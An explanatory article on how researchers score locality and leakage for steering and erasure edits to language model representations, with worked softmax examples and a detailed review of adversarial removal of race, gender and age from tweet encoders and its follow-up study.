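# Locality Tests for Representation Edits and the Leakage Problem in Adversarial Training

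## What a locality test asks and how it is scored

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it uses to predict the next word. To learn what the numbers represent, researchers often change some of them while the model runs and watch the output. If a change makes the model write "she" where it would have written "he", the changed numbers may well represent gender. They may also represent something broader, or nothing in particular, since a large enough change almost anywhere in a model will alter what it writes.

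A *locality test* guards against that second reading. The researcher measures how much the edit changed predictions unrelated to gender, such as the relative chances of "table" and "river". *Locality* is the degree to which an edit leaves such unrelated outputs unchanged. (Papers also use the terms selectivity, stability, isolation, faithfulness and surgicality for overlapping but not identical measures.) A *leakage test* applies to edits meant to remove a concept. The researcher trains a new classifier on the edited numbers, and if it predicts the concept better than chance, the concept has leaked. Both tests are needed because an edit that does nothing has perfect locality but removes none of the concept, while setting every number to zero prevents leakage but also destroys the model's unrelated predictions.

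### From hidden state to next word

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer the model computes a vector for each token, usually with hundreds or thousands of entries. This vector is the *representation*, or hidden state, *h*. To predict the next token, the model takes the hidden state at the last layer and forms its dot product with an output vector *w* for every token in the vocabulary. The result, *w·h*, is that token's *logit*. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities:

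P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / (sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary)

Adding 1 to every logit changes no probabilities, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide to experiments that copy hidden states from one run of a model into another. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so it doesn't depend on any other token's logit. But the probability of a single token depends on every logit through the sum in the softmax denominator, and this causes most of the trouble in scoring locality.

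### Probes, concept directions and edits

A *probe* is a classifier trained on a frozen model's representations to predict some property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A high score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) makes this point by citing Hewitt and Liang's earlier finding that, under some conditions, a probe beats chance even when the labels are linguistically meaningless noise, which the model almost certainly had no use for.

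Many probes are linear, and a linear probe comes with a vector. If *v·h* tends to be high for plural subjects and low for singular ones, *v* is a candidate *concept direction*, a vector in representation space along which the concept varies. Another way to get a concept direction is to compare average hidden states. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) took 500 generated responses that displayed a trait such as "evil" or "joy" and 500 that did not, averaged the hidden states of each set, and subtracted one average from the other. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, list four families of methods (activation differences, linear probes, unsupervised techniques such as principal component analysis, and direct training of the vector). They cite a case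 in which directions from probes were much less effective than activation differences at steering a model towards truthfulness. So the direction that best measures a concept need not be the one that best changes it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accordingly distinguishes the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can modify it.

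*Steering* adds a multiple of the concept direction to the representation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and the sign. *Erasure* changes representations so that nothing can predict the concept from them any longer. In its simplest form it is a projection. For a *v* of length 1,

h′ = h − (v·h)v

and the new state satisfies v·h′ = 0 for every input. Steering with a fixed α shifts all hidden states by the same amount. Projection shifts each by its own amount, until two inputs that differed only along *v* have become identical. One direction is seldom enough in practice, and iterative erasure repeats the step with newly trained probes until they stop finding anything.

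Adversarial training instead changes the encoder, the network that computes the representation. The encoder trains alongside an *adversary*, a classifier that predicts the unwanted attribute, and learns to make it fail. The adversary's failure is weak evidence that the attribute has been removed, because the encoder has spent all of training learning to make that one classifier fail. A leakage test therefore uses an *attacker*, a classifier trained only after the encoder is frozen.

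### Why an edit counts as evidence

If a model uses property Z for task T, then removing Z from the representation should make the model worse at T. If the model does T just as well without Z, then Z was not contributing much. Elazar and colleagues built their method on this reasoning, which avoids the weakness of probes because it concerns what the model does and not only what a classifier can extract.

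But this inference assumes that the edit removed Z and little else. Suppose a model picks the right pronoun 95% of the time, and only 60% after an edit along a gender direction. If the odds among nouns, verbs and place names are unchanged, the loss of gender information is a natural explanation for the drop. If the model now also prefers "river" to "table" in a sentence about kitchens, the edit may have damaged its predictions in general, including those for pronouns. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes the same difficulty for powerful non-linear edits, which may change the target more thoroughly but can also do more collateral damage, making it hard to tell which of the two changed the model's behaviour.

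One influential definition of a concept direction, from Park and colleagues, requires locality. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) restates it as two conditions on a vector. Adding any positive multiple of the vector to any hidden state must raise the probability of the attribute, and must leave the probability of every *causally separable* attribute unchanged. Two attributes are causally separable when each can vary freely whatever the value of the other, as with male or female and English or French. Under this definition, a vector that turns "he" into "she" but also affects the choice of language is not the gender direction. Because the conditions cover every hidden state and every strength, a finite experiment can find a violation but cannot prove that there are none.

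Nguyen and Leng instead state the second condition as a ratio, requiring the joint probability of W and Z to change by the same factor as the probability of W alone. This is equivalent to keeping the probability of Z given W fixed. The conditional form is more useful for scoring.

They also point out that it is hard to decide which tokens are unrelated. The pair "king" and "queen" seems to pick out gender, but it also fits a change from words starting with *k* to words starting with *q*, or a step down in card rank. A direction computed from that pair might encode some of each. Such a direction would pass a locality test whose unrelated tokens include no playing cards and no words starting with *k*.

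### A worked example with four words

In this example, a model has a two-dimensional hidden state and a vocabulary of four words. The output vectors are he (1, 0), she (−1, 0), table (0, 1) and river (0, 0.5). The first coordinate is gender, so the concept direction is v = (1, 0). Erasing gender by projection moves the current hidden state from (1, 1) to (0, 1).

| Token | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
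|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 1 | 0 | 0.365 | 0.157 |
| she | −1 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.157 |
| table | 1 | 1 | 0.365 | 0.427 |
| river | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.259 |

The edit made "he" and "she" equally likely, as intended, and left the logits of "table" and "river" unchanged. Yet the probability of "table" rose from 0.365 to 0.427, because the pronouns' share of the denominator shrank. A researcher who scored locality by the probability of "table" would report a side effect that does not exist. The ratio of the probability of "table" to that of "river" stays at 1.65.

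The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of distance between two distributions, gives the same false alarm here. It is the sum over tokens of p·ln(p/q), where *p* is a token's probability before the edit and *q* its probability after. It is measured in nats and is zero when the distributions agree. Over all four words it is 0.158 nats, of which 0.136 comes from the change within the pair of pronouns and 0.022 from the transfer of probability between the pronouns and the nouns. The change within the pair of nouns contributes nothing.

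Renormalising the probabilities fixes this problem. Each unrelated token's probability is divided by the sum for all the unrelated tokens, both before and after the edit, and the score is the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions. "Table" has 0.622 of the pair's probability both before and after the edit, and "river" has 0.378, so the score is zero.

If "table" instead has the output vector (0.5, 1) and everything else stays the same, its logit is 1.5 before the edit and 1 after. The ratio of "table" to "river" falls from 2.72 to 1.65, the share of "table" within the pair falls from 0.731 to 0.622, and the renormalised KL is about 0.026 nats. This time the edit has changed the model's relative preference between two nouns that have no gender, which is a real locality failure. It happens because "table" has a component along the gender direction, so moving the state along that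 direction also changes the logit of "table". *Entangled features* are features that an edit cannot change separately, either because they share directions, as here, or because later layers combine them.

Raw probabilities can also stay the same when an edit has changed the output. With an output vector of (0.26, 1), the probability of "table" is 0.427 both before and after the edit, because its logit fell by 0.26 and the smaller denominator offset the loss almost exactly. But the ratio of "table" to "river" fell from 2.14 to 1.65.

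Renormalising can also hide damage. If an edit lowers the logits of all unrelated tokens by the same amount, their proportions don't change and the score is zero, even though the model may now predict a pronoun where it should predict a noun. It therefore makes sense to report the total probability of the unrelated group alongside the renormalised score. That total is harder to interpret because it also changes when only the pronoun logits change. In the table above, it rose from 0.586 to 0.686 even though the edit had no fault.

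### Where to look and which number to report

The example scores other tokens at the same position as the edit. This is a demanding test because the model predicts both the pronoun and the nouns from the same hidden state. A hand-picked list of unrelated tokens makes the comparison easy to interpret but limits it to failures that somebody expected. Tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary avoid that bias, but most will have tiny probabilities in any given context, and a few will be related to the concept.

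The alternative is to leave the edit on while the model reads other texts. This detects general damage, but it can be too easy to pass, at least for erasure. If the hidden state for a text about rivers has almost no component along the gender direction, *v·h* is close to zero and the projection barely changes the hidden state. Steering with a fixed α shifts the hidden state by the same amount regardless of *v·h*.

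The same question arises for edits to a model's weights, and one paper on them has a fairly complete design. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) measures side effects at three levels: other contexts that call for the same target tokens, the KL divergence of the full next-token distribution on random contexts, and likelihood on ordinary text (the WikiText-103 corpus) together with standard benchmark scores. It also applies 100 edits cumulatively, in three different orders, and repeats the measurements after 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100 edits. This can show whether small side effects add up, which testing one edit at a time cannot.

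Accuracy is the coarsest metric. It changes only when one token overtakes another, so an edit can cut the model's lead for the right answer from large to tiny without changing accuracy. Probability is finer but uneven. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Log-probability is more even, but it still includes the softmax denominator, so "table" gains 0.16 nats in the worked example even though its logit doesn't change. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference between two logits most, because it is unaffected by anything that raises or lowers both by the same amount. Their advice is about measuring an intended effect, but it also applies to locality if both tokens are unrelated to the concept.

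The choice of metric can change a conclusion. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, intervened on GPT-2 XL as it recalled facts and compared how much weight two metrics, probability and logit difference, gave to the last token of the sentence's subject. With one way of corrupting the input, the ratio expressing this weight was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. With another, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference.

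A difference between two logits is also limited because it covers only two tokens. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) found this problem in a common benchmark for edits to factual knowledge. On prompts near the edited fact, the benchmark compared the probability of the correct answer with that of the newly inserted one, so its score did not register when the edit made some third word the most likely. The paper's remedy was to measure the KL between the full next-token distributions of the edited and unedited models. The full KL is the right measure for nearby prompts that should not change at all. At a position where the edit is supposed to change something, the full KL mixes intended and unintended changes, so the renormalised version is better.

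Perplexity is the natural summary for running text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token. It takes little compute to measure, and a rise in it is a clear sign of general damage. Because it is an average, a severe change to a few rare words can barely affect it when thousands of other tokens are unchanged. It also ignores changes in how the model divides probability among the tokens that did not come next.

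### Edit strength

A locality score means little without the strength of the edit that produced it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explained why for a simplified model that is steered along a difference of means. If the model has fitted its training data perfectly, its loss (the average negative log-probability) is at a minimum, so for small steering strengths α the loss rises with the square of α. The coefficient is half the average variance of the changes that the steering step makes to the logits. They also measured the loss of real language models on a million tokens of web text and found the predicted U-shape around α = 0 in all of them.

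In the same simplified model, the intended change to a logit is proportional to α, so halving the strength halves the effect and quarters the damage. A weak enough edit will therefore get a good locality score along nearly any direction. Comparisons between two directions should use strengths that produce the same change in the target or, better, a range of strengths.

At the other end the loss levels off, because real models rescale the hidden state to a roughly fixed length before the output step. This rescaling causes locality failures that the four-word example left out. Suppose the toy model divides its hidden state by the root mean square of its entries, and steering with α = 2 moves (1, 1) to (3, 1). After rescaling, the state is about (1.34, 0.45), and the ratio of "table" to "river" has dropped from 1.65 to 1.25, although neither word has any gender component. As α grows further,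 the steering vector increasingly dominates the hidden state, and the output stops depending on the prompt.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in their model most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall as the edit strength α increases, and they observe the same pattern in real models. An unrelated token whose probability rises and then falls will return to its unedited value at some strength, and a test at only that strength would detect no change in that token.

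Values of α are not comparable across setups either. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the largest steering factor used was 3 for both a Gemma and a LLaMA model when the vector was added to every prompt and output token, but 50 for Gemma and 80 for LLaMA when it was added only to the last prompt token. Scaling the vector to the hidden state makes values easier to compare. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) multiplied a unit-length concept vector by α and by the length of the hidden state they were editing, so α = 1 adds a vector as long as the hidden state itself.

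### Random tokens and random directions

The word "random" has two meanings in this work that are easy to confuse. Random *tokens* are words from across the vocabulary, measured because their probabilities should not change. Random *directions* are used for comparison. In a *random-direction control*, the researcher repeats the whole edit along randomly chosen vectors, matched to the original in size or number, to see what any disturbance of that kind would do. An experiment can have one without the other. For example, a steering study that checks 1,000 random tokens but no random directions can measure how much the edit disturbed those tokens, but not whether an arbitrary push of the same length would have disturbed them more.

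In a clear example of this control, Zou and colleagues injected a concept vector at one of ten token positions and had the model name the position. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, the three models they tested were right 44% to 66% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy below 10%, so vector length does not explain the result. This control tests the *intended* effect and does not measure what either kind of vector did to other predictions.

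Erasure studies usually compare an edit with the removal of the same number of random directions, which can make the comparison too lenient. In a space with a thousand dimensions, a random direction holds on average a thousandth of a hidden state's squared length, so deleting one or two has almost no effect. A concept direction may hold much more. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) found that removing small numbers of random directions consistently had no impact on the task. A fairer test would match the distance that the edit moves the hidden state as well as the number of directions. The paper also reports the reverse experiment, which kept only a few random directions and deleted the rest. Some draws of as few as three directions preserved the model's original performance, while others fell far below it. A control therefore needs enough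 random draws to show this spread.

### Finding no change

Researchers most often report a pass as "We found no significant change in unrelated outputs," but a small test can easily miss a real change. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 unrelated questions correctly before the edit. The 95% interval around that figure is about six points either way, so a true loss of four or five points will usually count as no significant difference. To claim that an edit is local, a researcher has to say beforehand how large a change would matter and then show that the interval excludes a change that large.

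Sampling text from the model makes this worse. Park and colleagues had predicted that the probabilities of unrelated concepts stay constant under steering, and their experiments seemed to support this. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive that these probabilities generally change. They suggest that the earlier experiments may have used concepts nearly orthogonal to the steering vector, whose probabilities did stay constant, or tokens so improbable that the changes didn't show up in the sampled text. Their own experiments used 12 prompts with 32 completions each, 384 in all. If an edit raised the chance of some word at a given position from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand, its expected number of appearances there would rise from 0.04 to 0.4, so the samples would most likely miss a tenfold change. Reading the probabilities directly avoids the problem and takes no more compute than generating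 the text.

### Two errors

If an edit to a representation is incomplete, finding no effect is uninformative because the model may have kept using whatever the edit left behind. An observed effect is also uninformative when the edit is not local, since the edit may have caused it by changing something other than the concept.

Rozanova and colleagues caught the first error using a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The examples were built so that the answer depends on exactly two features: the relation between two swapped words (for example, whether "dog" becomes "animal") and whether the surrounding sentence preserves or reverses that relation. They erased the first feature from one large RoBERTa model. The probe's accuracy fell by 40 points, from 81% to about chance, while accuracy on the task changed by 0.06 points. By the standard argument, this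 means the model does not use the relation between the words.

Then they erased the correct answer. A classifier cannot do well on a task if the vector it reads contains no trace of the answer, so a working edit would have made accuracy collapse. In four of five models, accuracy changed by less than two points; in the fifth, it fell by 16.5. (In two of those four, the erasure had not lowered the probe's accuracy either, so there was little reason to expect a change.) The answer was probably also encoded outside the few deleted directions, where the model's final classifier could still use it. Whatever the cause, the earlier null result reflects how the edit performed and is very weak evidence about the model.

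*Completeness*, how thoroughly an edit changes or removes its target, therefore needs its own measurement. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure it with "validation probes", which they train separately from the probes that guide the edit. After an ideal erasure, a validation probe assigns equal probability to every value of the property. If the property has two values and the probe still assigns 0.9 to one of them, the total variation distance from an even split is 0.4. The largest possible distance is 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. Selectivity applies the same formula to a property that the edit should have left alone, using the distance between the probe's predictions before and after the edit. An edit that does nothing scores a perfect 1 on selectivity, so Canby and colleagues combine the two scores in a harmonic mean,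 which is low if either score is low.

They tried this on BERT, an older language model that fills in masked words. The edit targeted the grammatical number of the subject and was supposed to leave the number of a nearby distracting noun unchanged. Selectivity dropped for every method once the edit was strong enough. At each method's best setting in the final layer, iterative erasure reached a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78, while a gradient-based method that pushes the representation towards the opposite number reached 0.89 and 0.40. A null result from the erasure could therefore mean that the edit left much of the target information in place, and a drop in accuracy from the gradient-based edit could come from damage to other information. These selectivity scores come from probing the representation for a single other property, so a locality test on the outputs is still needed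 to show what happened to the rest of the model's vocabulary.

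## Demographic attributes that survived adversarial training

Incomplete removal is harder to notice when it happens during training, because the training run produces a score that seems to confirm success. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that this score can mislead. They trained networks to classify tweets while hiding the writer's race, gender or age. During training, the adversary predicted the hidden attribute little or no better than chance. They then trained an attacker with the same design as the adversary on the same data, and it beat chance for every attribute.

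Elazar and Goldberg were concerned about fairness. A system that ranks job applicants by their letters can discriminate by race even if it has no record of their race, because wording correlates with race. They knew of no suitable public data on hiring, credit or insurance, so they used two harmless tasks based on tweets. In the sentiment task, the network predicts whether a tweet contained positive or negative emojis. In the mention task, it predicts whether the tweet addressed another user. The researchers deleted the emojis and usernames beforehand.

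### One encoder and two losses

The network has three parts. The encoder is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design than the models behind today's chatbots. It reads a tweet *x* and updates a vector of 300 numbers at each word, and the final vector, h(x), represents the whole tweet. A task classifier *c* predicts the task label *y* from h(x), and the adversary *adv* predicts the protected attribute *z* from the same vector. Both are small networks with one hidden layer.

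Each classifier has its own loss L. The adversary adjusts its weights to make L(adv(h(x)), z) small. The encoder and the task classifier adjust theirs to minimise

L(c(h(x)), y) − λ·L(adv(h(x)), z)

Because of the minus sign, a higher adversary loss lowers the encoder's loss. The weight λ sets how important hiding the attribute is relative to doing the task well.

Ordinary training pushes all weights towards lower loss, but here the encoder has to raise a loss that the adversary is lowering. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, had already found a simple way to do both at once. They wanted image classifiers trained on one kind of picture, such as synthetic images, to work on another kind, so they looked for features that would not reveal which kind a picture was. Their *gradient reversal layer* sits between the encoder and the adversary. When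 the network makes a prediction, the layer passes h(x) on unchanged. When the training algorithm works backwards from the adversary's loss to find out how each weight should change, the layer multiplies the gradient by −λ. The adversary's own weights get the usual correction and the encoder's weights get the opposite one. For an encoder weight θ and a step size μ, each update is

θ ← θ − μ(∂L_task/∂θ − λ·∂L_adv/∂θ)

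Elazar and Goldberg say an attribute has *leaked* if someone can train a classifier to predict it from h(x) above chance, and call it *guarded* otherwise. One such classifier is enough to prove a leak, but no number of failed attempts proves that the attribute is guarded.

Guarding would be useful because, as Elazar and Goldberg show in a supplement, a classifier that uses a guarded representation gives each label equally often to both groups on balanced data (demographic parity). They also claim that its error rates must be equal across the groups, but this does not follow. Suppose the representation is the true sentiment for tweets by white authors and a coin toss for tweets by Black authors. It has the same distribution in both groups, so it reveals nothing about race. But a classifier that uses it to predict sentiment is always right for white authors and right only half the time for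 Black authors.

### The tweets

The race data came from DIAL, a collection of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. An earlier project predicted its race labels from each author's location and choice of words. Elazar and Goldberg kept tweets whose label had a confidence above 80%, and used African-American English and Standard American English as stand-ins for Black and white authors. Since the labels depend partly on wording, an attacker that predicts them is to some degree recovering dialect. Elazar and Goldberg call the data an extreme case.

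The gender and age labels came from PAN16, a dataset of 436 Twitter users with up to 1,000 tweets each. Annotators determined each user's gender and age group (18 to 34, or 35 and over) with the help of LinkedIn profiles. Each experiment used about 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 development tweets for measuring accuracy.

Every set had equal numbers of tweets for each combination of task label and protected group, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. This balance also prevents a correlation between label and group from being mistaken for leakage. If women had written most of the positive tweets, for example, a representation of sentiment alone would predict gender. With 10,000 tweets, the 95% interval around 50% is about one percentage point either way, if the tweets are independent.

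### What the attackers recovered

Elazar and Goldberg first trained encoders without an adversary. An attacker predicted race from the sentiment encoder's representations with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for a network trained directly to predict race. The sentiment encoder had therefore kept some of the available information about race, even though race did not help predict sentiment.

When the data was skewed so that one group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, the attacker's accuracy rose to 73.5%. This attacker was trained and tested on balanced tweets, so it could not succeed by predicting sentiment. An attacker could also predict race with 84.7% accuracy from the output of DeepMoji, a widely used encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis.

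After the adversary was added, its accuracy soon dropped to around 50% and fluctuated there for the rest of training. For sentiment and race, it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. An attacker with the same architecture, trained on the same tweets and tested on the same development set, reached 56.0%.

| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker, encoder trained without adversary (%) | Attacker, encoder trained with adversary (%) | Adversary's distance from 50% (points) | Task accuracy without and with adversary (%) |
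|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 1.0 | 67.4, 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 3.9 | 81.2, 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 0.5 | 77.5, 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 0.4 | 74.7, 72.5 |

Elazar and Goldberg summarise the gap between attacker and adversary as Δ, the difference between their accuracies' distances from 50%. For sentiment and race, the attacker scored 56.0% and the adversary 49.0%, which are 6.0 and 1.0 points from chance, so Δ is 5.0 rather than 7.0. With two equally common groups, a classifier that scores 49% is as informative as one that scores 51%, because reversing its answers would make it right 51% of the time. Likewise, one of their attackers scored 42.8% for gender, which is as informative as 57.2%.

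Adversarial training cut the attacker's margin over chance by more than half for sentiment and race, from 14.5 points to 6.0. For gender, it cut the margin by only about a sixth while lowering task accuracy by almost two points.

An attacker with 56% accuracy can infer little from a single tweet, but much more from many tweets by the same author. If its errors are independent, a majority vote over 100 tweets by one author is right nearly 90% of the time. Real errors for one author will be correlated, which lowers that figure, but the leak per person can still be large.

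Elazar and Goldberg next ran the test on 166,000 tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training, and the attacker's accuracy rose to 59.7%. They had expected a rise, because the encoder had learned to hide race only in the training tweets. To check whether the leak was confined to unseen tweets, they trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy would have been 50% if the training tweets no longer leaked the attributes. It was 62.2% for race with the sentiment encoder, 64.3% for race with the mention encoder, 58.1% for gender and 59.7% for age.

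Overfitting of that kind therefore does not explain the leak. The check also counts against the paper's explanation for the rise to 59.7%, since the sentiment encoder hid race no better in its own training tweets than in new ones. The rise may have occurred because an encoder represents its training tweets slightly differently from new ones. The attacker that scored 56.0% was trained on the encoder's training tweets and tested on new ones, which would have put it at a disadvantage.

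### Why a failing adversary is weak evidence

The adversary's score measures how well one classifier predicts the attribute while that classifier and the encoder are both still changing. This isn't enough to show that the attribute is gone, because another classifier trained later on the finished encoder might still recover it.

A toy case shows how much an adversary's accuracy during training can differ from that of a classifier trained afterward. Suppose the representation is a single number, +1 for authors in group A and −1 for authors in group B. The adversary learns that positive means A and is always right. The encoder then reverses the signs, making the adversary always wrong until it learns the new rule, and the cycle repeats. Over the whole run the adversary is right about half the time, although the number always reveals the group perfectly. A new classifier trained on the frozen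 encoder's output will be 100% accurate.

Let L* be the lowest loss that any classifier of the adversary's type could reach on the current representation. To hide a balanced binary attribute from all such classifiers, the encoder has to raise L* to ln 2 (about 0.693 nats), the loss from giving both groups a probability of one half. But the encoder is trained against the current adversary's loss, which is never below L* and can be far above it. The encoder can therefore raise that loss by making this particular adversary predict badly, without changing L*. In the toy case, L* stays close to zero throughout.

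Ganin and Lempitsky wrote that the classifier's loss is one way to estimate how different two sets of features are, provided that training has made the classifier optimal. They also wrote that the features keep changing as learning progresses.

*Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes* (2018) gives direct evidence that an encoder can hide information from an adversary without removing it. A network learned a physics task while an adversary tried to read a misleading cue, local stability, from its representation. After 120 epochs, the researchers froze the main network and kept training the adversary. The adversary's accuracy recovered completely, to the level of a probe on a network that had never had an adversary. The researchers concluded that the original training had only made the information harder to reach "by constantly shifting the representation".

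In the same experiment, the adversary improved the main network's performance on its task, apparently by making the network rely less on the misleading cue, even though the cue was still fully recoverable. An attacker's success, like any probe's, therefore does not show whether the task classifier uses the information.

An attacker can also outperform an adversary because it is a stronger model. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that adversaries trained alongside an encoder predicted the attribute badly, while adversaries trained afterwards predicted it easily. The researchers attribute this to encoders and adversaries getting stuck together in a poor solution, but they acknowledge that the later adversaries may have been stronger. Elazar and Goldberg's design largely rules out that second explanation, because their attacker had the same architecture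 and training data as the adversary.

Better optimisation might not close the gap either. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data and the classifiers, an encoder free of the concept is not an equilibrium of the adversarial objective. Even if training reached such an encoder, reintroducing some of the concept would improve the objective. The proof covers a simplified setting, so it shows that adversarial training can fail in principle, but not how often it fails in practice.

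### Attempts to strengthen the adversary

If the adversary was too weak, a stronger one should have helped. Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen it in three ways: they enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, varied λ between 0.5 and 5, and trained the encoder against several adversaries at once. Each of these adversaries started from different random weights, in the hope that they would pick up on different traces of the attribute, and the encoder had to defeat all of them.

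For sentiment and race, larger adversaries did not help, and the attacker scored between 56.2% and 58.1%. Changing λ did not help either. At λ = 3 the attacker reached 60.2%, and at λ = 5 the network failed to learn the sentiment task. Using two adversaries gave 57.4%, worse than using one. Five brought the attacker down to 54.8%, the best result for this pair, but with ten the network again failed to learn the sentiment task.

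The gender and age encoders responded better to adversarial training. Five adversaries cut the attacker's accuracy for gender from 58.5% to 54.1%. For age, the attacker's lowest accuracy was 53.2%, at λ = 5, but accuracy on the mention task fell from 72.5% to 69.0%.

These results fluctuate. As the adversary for gender grew from 300 to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 units, the attacker's accuracy went from 58.5% to 58.1%, 58.9% and 56.7%. Elazar and Goldberg give a single figure for each setting, so it is hard to tell an improvement of one or two points, such as the drop from 56.0% to 54.8%, from random variation between runs. Choosing the best of a dozen settings by its score on the development tweets also exaggerates how well that setting works. The finding that no setting reduced the attacker's accuracy to chance for any attribute is more reliable.

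On the skewed tweets, one standard adversary reduced the attacker's accuracy for race from 73.5% to 60.6%, and five reduced it to 58.6%. Every other variation that could still learn the task leaked more than the single standard adversary, with attacker accuracy as high as 70.8%. The skewed tweets are the closest case to real hiring or credit data, where the protected attribute and the outcome are usually correlated.

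They also tried deeper adversaries, combinations of the three methods, restarting the adversary from fresh weights at regular intervals, and giving it a head start of some epochs before its gradient reached the encoder. None of these worked. The last two failures count slightly against the account of a moving contest, since both changes should make it harder for the encoder to succeed by fooling a single adversary. But the contest resumes after each restart or head start, so neither change is a clean test of the account.

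### Where the leak was

The encoder could carry race information in its word table, which assigns a vector to each word, or in the LSTM that combines those vectors. Elazar and Goldberg swapped these parts between a leaky sentiment encoder (64.5% leakage) and their best guarded one (54.8%). Leakage was 59.3% with the guarded LSTM and leaky word table, and 67.8% with the leaky LSTM and guarded word table, which is higher than in the original leaky encoder. Most of the leak therefore came from how the LSTM combined words. The hybrids still performed the sentiment task about as well as the originals, so the swap had not broken them.

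To find which tweets still revealed their writers' demographic attributes, the researchers repeated the adversarial training ten times and trained an attacker on each encoder. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 development tweets, and they were right about 776 (82%). The overall accuracy of 56% therefore combines a minority of tweets that leak heavily with many that hardly leak at all. Some of the revealing tweets from one group contain unusual spellings such as "Bestfrand" or constructions such as "Going over Bae house", while some from the other group mention getting a tan or doing Spanish homework.

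Elazar and Goldberg suspected that rare words contributed to the leak. A word that appears only a few times in training gets few updates, so adversarial training has little chance to remove information about race from its vector. They compared words from tweets that the attackers predicted consistently with words from tweets on which the attackers split evenly, excluding words that occurred in both. The words from the consistently predicted tweets were significantly rarer. This fits the hypothesis, but it would also be true if rare words were more distinctive of a dialect to begin with. Moreover, the missing updates would matter in the table of word vectors, which was the smaller source of the leak.

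### New authors and other collections

A year later, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up study that Elazar co-authored, questioned what the attackers had learned. It distinguishes three kinds of correlation that an attacker can exploit. Some hold almost everywhere, such as those involving the phrase "as a mother". Some hold only in a particular kind of text. For example, the word "bling" may suggest one age group in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films. Others occur by chance in one finite data set.

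The original study split its tweets into training and development sets at random. The gender and age data came from only 436 authors, so most probably had tweets in both sets. An attacker could then score above 50% by recognising individuals, for instance by the football team they always write about, without learning anything about men or women in general.

Barrett and colleagues repeated the mention experiments and set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. They also tested the attackers, without retraining them, on tweets from other collections and on blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. Asterisks mark the accuracies that they report as significantly different from chance.

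| Test texts | Age, no adversary (%) | Age, with adversary (%) | Gender, no adversary (%) | Gender, with adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New authors, same collection | 67.9* | 53.5* | 56.8* | 53.7* |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.9 | 52.6 |
| Another labelled tweet collection | – | – | 51.6* | 50.7* |
| Blogs | 50.6* | 55.1* | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 49.3 |
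| Social media posts | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 48.3 |

Outside the original collection, most of the figures are close to 50%, including those for the encoders trained without an adversary, which had leaked the most. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had relied on patterns specific to one sample, and that the biases found in 2018 would not affect the model's decisions about new samples.

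Two further checks support the same conclusion. In the first, the researchers selected the tweets for which the attackers had predicted the author's gender most confidently, and asked 28 people to guess the gender on a nine-point scale. The guesses did not differ significantly between male and female authors. In the second, the researchers approximated the attackers with a simpler model that shows which phrases matter, and those phrases had no obvious connection with gender or age.

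Barrett and colleagues' own results limit this conclusion, though. After adversarial training, the attackers still scored significantly above chance on new authors from the same collection, at 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. The researchers also trained ten attackers on random halves of the data, which averaged about the same for gender and 55.3% for age. Without an adversary, the age attacker reached 67.9% on new authors, so it had clearly learned more than how to recognise individuals. One result, for age, also carried over to a different kind of text, with 55.1% on blogs.

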